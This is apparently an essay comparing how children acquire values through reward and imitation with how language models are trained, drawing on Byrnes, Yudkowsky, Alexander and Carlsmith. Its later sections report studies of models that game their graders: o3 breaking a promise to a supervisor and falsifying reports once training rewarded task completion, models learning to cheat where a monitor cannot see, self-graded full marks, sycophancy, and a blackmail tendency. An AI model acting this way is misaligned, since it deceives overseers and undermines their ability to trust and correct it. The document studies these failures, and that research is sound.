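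Pluralism fits the evidence from children, which has repeatedly suggested more than one cause. But a theory that allows any mixture of mechanisms can explain any result, so it is useful only if pluralists specify in advance which mechanism sustains which norm. For example, if boys wait their turn only for praise, they should start pushing in once they are sure that no one who might praise them can see.

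### Sympathy reward and approval reward

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes a single inborn circuit for social reward. Its effects depend on whether a child regards another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about the child.

| | The other person is not thinking about the child | The other person is thinking about the child |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: it feels good if the friend is happy and bad if the friend suffers | Approval reward: it feels good if the friend is pleased with the child and bad if the friend is displeased |
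| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: it feels good if the enemy suffers | Provocation reward: it feels good to pick a fight |

Sympathy reward depends on how the other person seems to be doing, so it can fail if the child is not thinking about them, does not see them as a person, or wrongly believes that they are fine. It is also weaker if they seem unimportant. A child may also feel it for a teddy bear. This would explain why the same girl can be tender with her toys and indifferent to a classmate whom nobody likes.

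Byrnes also tries to explain how the circuit could work when nobody else is there, starting with a spider example. Genes can specify a circuit that responds to the sight of a big spider, but not one that responds to knowing that a spider is somewhere in the room. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would soon learn to deal with spiders by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain learns to predict when the inborn response is due, and that this prediction can trigger the response by itself. The thought of the spider is then unpleasant too, so closing one's eyes does not help.

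A girl could feel bad at the thought of a friend crying at home, and approval reward could work through imagination too. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes argues that people get some of this reward just by thinking of what their friends and the people they admire would say, which is supposed to explain why they take pride in following norms even when nobody is watching. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner presses a reward button after noticing that it has followed the rules. The robot would learn to want its owner to notice, whereas approval reward responds to a person's own thoughts.

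An imagined reward could stop a value from fading. In the earlier example, the girl's estimate for sharing fell from 0.488 to about 0.05 after ten acts that brought her nothing. If she thinks of her mother's approval each time, and the thought is worth 0.3, the estimate after ten acts is

0.3 + (0.488 − 0.3) × 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.32

It will settle at 0.3 for as long as the thought keeps its effect.

Much of this is hypothesis. Byrnes places the circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem, deep in the brain, but the groups of cells are hypothetical, and Byrnes admits that the details of approval reward in humans are not settled. The theory must also explain why the reward persists, since the brain's predictions should improve with experience. A girl who has often shared in private knows that her mother did not find out and did not smile, yet her brain must still produce reward when she thinks of that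 smile.

Children's protests when a puppet plays a harmless game the wrong way are also hard to explain by approval reward. Byrnes thinks approval reward also leads people to punish those who break norms, but a child can expect approval for this only if she already knows that people approve of it. Approval reward can therefore explain why punishment continues once it is common more easily than how it begins. Sympathy for a victim could start it when someone gets hurt, but not in the puppet's case, where there is no victim.

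### Could the internal-reward explanation fail?

Critics can fairly object that "everything is internal reward" is an empty claim. If the reward function is left open, we can set r to 1 for whatever a child does and to 0 for every alternative, and the formula will reproduce her behaviour. Being able to describe imitation as reinforcement learning is therefore not evidence that reward causes it.

Each of the particular theories restricts what can count as a reward or what a reward can do, so researchers can design tests that it could fail.

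| Claim | Test | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing a parent share acts as a reward | Play an unfamiliar tune whenever the parent shares | Children share more but like the tune no better than other tunes |
| Sharing has become an end in itself | Let children earn stickers by sharing, then give them so many that they no longer want any | They stop sharing |
| Sympathy reward requires seeing someone as a friend | Let children watch a friend and a rival lose a toy | Both losses upset them equally |
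| Approval reward can work through thought alone | Before a private choice, ask some children to think of a person they admire and others to think of a favourite place | Both groups share equally |
| A habit that brings no reward fades | Let children share many times in private | They go on sharing, with no sign of pleasure or relief |

Mauter and Liljeholm ran something close to the first test with adults, and the reward explanation failed it. A defender could reply that a parent's choices are rewarding even if strangers' choices are not. That may be true, and an experiment with parents could test it. If the parents' choices also had no effect on what the children liked, the defender would have to give up the reward explanation or make another exception.

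The last test is the hardest to interpret, because a brain could produce a reward that no one has learned to measure. Researchers could instead estimate the size of the reward in one situation and use it to predict behaviour in another. Suppose a girl will give up two stickers, but not three, to cheer up a friend. If she does this for a sympathy reward worth between two and three stickers, she should also turn down an offer of two stickers, but not three, in order to cheer up the same friend in a different way that takes no effort. If the number of stickers she would forgo varied widely between tasks even though the friend was equally sad each time, a single sympathy reward would be a poor explanation of her kindness.

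## Comparing a child's upbringing with the training of a neural network

Pope and Turner studied children to find out whether AI systems could learn to care about people. The analogy can be stated as three premises and a conclusion.

1. Children learn their values by reinforcement, driven by fairly simple inborn reward circuits.
2. Most children come to care about other people, at least some of the time.
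3. Training a neural network by reinforcement resembles a child's learning in the ways that matter.
4. A network could therefore come to care about people too, given suitable rewards.

Research on children bears on the first two premises. The second is fairly safe to assume, since even toddlers leave a toy to help a stranger who offers no reward. The first is much less certain, because imitation or more elaborate inborn drives could explain many of the same results. If children become kind partly because evolution gave them something like Byrnes's approval reward, a network that lacks it may turn out differently. Studies of children cannot establish the third premise, because it depends on how networks learn.

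A neural network is a program whose output depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers usually train a large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, in three stages.

1. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word in an enormous collection of mostly human-written text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This is self-supervised learning.
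2. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns in the same way to reproduce example answers, which people or other models have written.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to each question, a grader scores them, and the algorithm makes the better answers more likely. The grader may be another model, or a program that tests whether some code works.

Most of the imitation therefore comes before the reward, whereas a child's brain probably does both from birth.

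### "Don't steal" or "don't get caught"

Reinforcement can teach a different rule from the one the teacher intended. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, discussed this problem in a chatroom with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI will probably be disastrous for humanity. Alexander began with a story psychologists tell, in which parents punish a child for stealing and the child learns some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing". A few people, such as sociopaths, learn only the second rule, but most develop a real aversion to theft. Alexander asked why an AI would not develop the same aversion.

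Yudkowsky replied with an analogy to animals that grow thicker fur in cold weather. The cold does not supply the design of the fur, and an animal of another species might not grow any. Growing fur in response to cold takes more inborn machinery than growing it regardless of the weather. Yudkowsky thinks children similarly have inborn parts that the right experiences assemble into something like ordinary morality. A neural network would not have these parts, so the same experiences would not produce the same result.

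Alexander suggested a simpler explanation. A five-year-old steals a biscuit, and his parents punish him. His brain tries two rules, "never steal" and "steal only when you won't get caught", but he is so bad at judging when he is safe that his parents often catch him. "Never steal" works better, so he settles on it and never tests it again.

Suppose a biscuit is worth 2 to the boy and a scolding costs him 7. If he steals only when he thinks he is safe, and his parents catch him in a share p of these cases, a theft is worth on average

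2 − 7p

The expected value of a theft is negative if p, the chance of being caught, is above about 29%. If they catch him half the time, he loses an average of 1.5 per theft and does better not to steal. By the age of twelve, he might get away with it nine times out of ten and gain an average of 1.3 per theft, but he would have to start stealing again to find out. Fear of the biscuit tin can last for the same reason, since a child who avoids the tin doesn't learn whether he would still be caught.

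Yudkowsky accepted that learning could work like this in principle. A child might learn never to press a red button, and never discover that pressing it is fine if a blue button is pressed too. But he thought it implausible that evolution had left people without inborn machinery for dealing with something as important as theft. One argument, which he called facile, was that the Soviet Union had tried to train children into a new kind of human being and failed. Another came from the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to check a rule. They do better when the rule is about cheating than when it is about letters and numbers.

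Neither argument is strong. The Soviet Union was not a controlled experiment, and its failure shows at most that one set of rewards did not work. Adults may be good at spotting cheats because they have had more practice with people than with abstract rules about cards.

Experiments on children are more informative, and some of them count against Alexander's explanation. If "never steal" lasts because the consequences of breaking the rule looked so bad, a severe threat should restrain children for longer than a mild one. But when Freedman told boys not to play with a robot, the mild threat restrained them for longer. Hartshorne and May's pupils also cheated more when it was safe, so many of them had learned something about not getting caught. These results do not show that Yudkowsky's inborn parts exist, however, because the mildly threatened boys may have learned to think of themselves as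 well behaved.

Yudkowsky also explained how genes could build such parts with few instructions. The human genome has three billion letters, each with four possibilities, which comes to 750 megabytes. If a tenth of this is not junk, and a tenth of that concerns the brain's wiring, only 7.5 megabytes are available for the wiring, and evolution has to reuse what is already there. People predict what others will do partly by imagining themselves in their place. A small extra circuit could make them feel some of what they imagine, so that they wince when someone else drops a rock on his foot.

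The percentages are guesses, but the proposal is close to Byrnes's sympathy reward. It also shows where Yudkowsky disagrees with shard theory. Pope and Turner think that genes cannot find learned thoughts in the brain, so a circuit like this would need some way to tell when a person is imagining someone else.

Alexander then asked whether engineers could copy whatever structure makes children learn "don't steal". Yudkowsky doubted that anything like current training methods could do it. Alexander concluded that the comparison had conflated two kinds of learning. Evolution shaped the human brain over millions of years, and children then learn by a different method. When developers train a network, they have to use a single process for both.

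### Who sets the reward, and what can earn it

However, developers choose the network's reward function, while the child's came from evolution. The table compares networks and children in this and other respects.

| | Child | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning | Inborn reward circuits and learning biases | Random weights in a structure that developers chose |
| Who or what sets the reward function | Evolution | Developers |
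| What can earn reward | Tastes, other people's moods and probably thoughts | Mostly finished answers |
| Whom the learner imitates | People nearby, while also receiving reward | Millions of writers, mostly before any reward |
| What the learner knows about reward at first | Nothing | A good deal, from text about AI |

A grader's score resembles external reward because a developer decides what earns it, as a parent does with praise, but it also resembles internal reward because it changes the network's weights directly. A parent's praise affects what a child learns only through the child's own reward function, which may register it as a punishment. Developers therefore have more control than parents, but the network has no reward function of its own to protect it from their mistakes.

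Children cannot rewrite their own reward function, but a language model can be trained on rewards it sets itself. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a toy project in which a small language model scored its own answers from 0 to 9, and the scores were used as the reward. The 60 runs ended up somewhat different from one another. Some models wrote that they had human-like feelings, one produced hyphenated nonsense, and another wrote that its own draft deserved full marks.

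Byrnes argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that a more important difference is that human reward can respond to thoughts. Byrnes gives the example of an 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class because she wants to be a doctor in 15 years. In the Q-learning formula, even with a discount factor γ of 0.99 per day, a reward that far off would count for practically nothing. She has also never been a doctor, so she cannot have learned how rewarding it is. Byrnes thinks she takes the class because imagining the approval of people she admires makes her feel proud today.

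Nearly all reward functions in the reinforcement learning (RL) literature respond only to what the learner does and what happens as a result. Byrnes calls them "behaviorist" and expects future RL agents to lack approval reward unless programmers write it into the code. Nobody yet knows how to do that, and a copy of the human version might work differently in an AI system, which would not grow up in a human body or at human speed.

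Developers can have a monitor read a language model's written reasoning and penalise any cheating it finds. However, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor cannot detect. This closely resembles a child learning "don't get caught". If Byrnes is right about people, though, a girl's own reward function still responds to a mean thought she hides from her friends.

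### What imitation contributes

Today's language models often behave considerately, although nobody has given them approval reward. Byrnes attributes this largely to imitation, since people do have approval reward, and models trained to predict what people write will reproduce some of the behavior that results from it. If so, a polite chatbot is poor evidence that reinforcement leads to kindness, because much of its politeness may have come from its training text. Pessimists argue that such behavior is superficial and will break down as models become more capable. Byrnes takes no side on this, as he expects the most powerful future systems to be a different kind that relies more on reinforcement learning.

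Imitation may also make it easier for reinforcement to teach the right thing. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that pretraining gives a model concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, so later training can build motives around them. Natural selection, by contrast, could not make people want to pass on their genes as such, because until recently nobody had a concept of genes. The argument should appeal to defenders of shard theory, who think that a value can attach only to something the learner already has a concept of. But understanding honesty does not make a model honest, just as psychopaths can apparently know that hitting is wrong without minding it.

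Models also pick up traits that nobody meant to teach them. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) attribute many of the safety-related traits of Google's Gemini to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on example answers. These traits included a tendency to resort to blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about the date. Both came largely from the model that had written the example answers. For some small sets of questions, having a different model write the answers removed these traits, but removing those questions from the training data did not.

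Supervised fine-tuning resembles modelling in that a network can pick up incidental features of its examples, much as the children in Bandura's first experiment picked up the adult's incidental remarks. But a child has some choice about whom to copy, whereas developers choose the examples for fine-tuning.

### How human-like a safe motive has to be

A network may be safe without a child's values, even if its training differs from a childhood in all these ways. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that current methods will give AI systems strange drives, with catastrophic results. Carlsmith agrees that the drives may well be strange but disputes that they make catastrophe nearly certain.

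Carlsmith imagines one AI system that is motivated by honesty and another motivated by "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour in training. The second would act differently in some possible situations, but it could still refuse to lie in every situation where lying would be dangerous. Two honest people may likewise disagree about odd cases. Programs that recognise cats can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no human would make.

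The argument depends on the motive's purpose. If an AI system were to remake the world according to its values, small errors in those values could be disastrous. Carlsmith wants systems that follow instructions and reject harmful options, which leaves more room for error. The equivalent in a child is closer to a lasting prohibition than to love of other people. Prohibitions are also the values a learner can most easily keep without further reward.

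Carlsmith's optimism is limited. A system might find a harmful course of action that its prohibitions do not cover, or its other goals might outweigh them. It might also behave well during training only to avoid correction. Strange motives make these failures harder to predict, and Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to depend on such motives in systems smarter than people. The comparison with recognising cats is helpful only if the system isn't misleading its developers, and recent experiments give some reason to worry that it might be.

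### What reinforcement has taught language models

A model that does what its grader rewards and one that does what its developers want will behave identically as long as the grader and the developers agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart.

1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents.
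2. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one thing and the users or developers preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared their behaviour. The more closely it followed the grader's supposed preferences, the more "reward-seeking" they considered the model.

Researchers tested OpenAI's o3 at four stages of its training, using a version that had received no safety training. They gave the model documents in which the grader's preferences conflicted with another authority's. Some of these preferences were trivial, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, the model's choices increasingly matched the grader's preferences as reinforcement learning went on. Its choices changed much less when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users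 and EU law.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents in which the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

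The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In one example, the late model's written reasoning included the question "Would grader mark that as a pass?" before it broke its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, had a similar result.

This is good evidence that a network can learn to be honest only when honesty earns reward. But the increase was smaller and less consistent on two of the four main coding tests, and Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they used. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, written under the username vigji (2026), reports that the method did not produce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

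The result is awkward for shard theory but does not refute it. Turner argued in 2022 that a model can earn high reward without having a concept of reward. Unlike the baby in the juice example, who knows nothing about her reward circuits, a language model has already read about graders. If it reasons about what the grader will reward and then receives a high score, shard theory implies that training will strengthen this reasoning. The theory can therefore explain why o3 sided with the grader, but this explanation removes one reason to expect networks to turn out like children.

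This version of o3 had learned mainly from tasks that tested its abilities, which is a little like rewarding a child only for good school marks. The experiment therefore does not show that a better reward function would fail.

A further question is why one trait spreads during training and another does not. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe the change with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait that one can see in a model's answers,

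change in the trait's average level = Cov(ω, s)

Here s is how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which a training step multiplies that answer's probability. Their covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait become more likely. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user. If a training step makes these answers 1.2 times as likely and the others 0.8 times as likely, the covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, and agreement rises from 50% to 60%. Agreement rises whether the grader rewards agreement itself or something that tends to go with it.

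Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's suggestion, and only correct answers earned reward. When at least half of the suggestions were right during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in later tests. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is better than a guess, so a model that is bad at arithmetic gains by following it. Similarly, if children learn kindness from a smile detector, they could also learn flattery from it, since both make people smile.

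According to the equation, a trait that never appears cannot spread. Bandura similarly objected to Miller and Dollard that nobody can reward a child for an act the child has not yet performed. Imitation can supply the first examples in both children and networks. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* adds that what a network learns from reinforcement can depend on the strategies it tries at the start. So two networks with the same reward function could learn different values because they had imitated different text.

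Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, with the aim of helping developers deal with the causes of unwanted traits. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to explore one possible pressure, the variety of the training, and suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If working out what the grader wants is useful in many kinds of task, practising it in one task helps in the others, so it can become dominant even if it is rare at first. The model assumes that getting better at a task through reward-seeking does not help a network do it in the ordinary way, which its author admits is probably unrealistic. Reward-seeking also need not develop, since a network could in principle memorise a good action for every task.

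A childhood is at least as varied as this kind of training, so by the same reasoning we would expect children to learn to please whoever rewards them. To some extent they do, and the youngest children in House's study may have shared because an adult had said it was right. But no one person controls all of a child's rewards and punishments. A boy who talks his teacher out of punishing him still hears the classmate he hit crying, which is itself a punishment if crying is unpleasant to hear.
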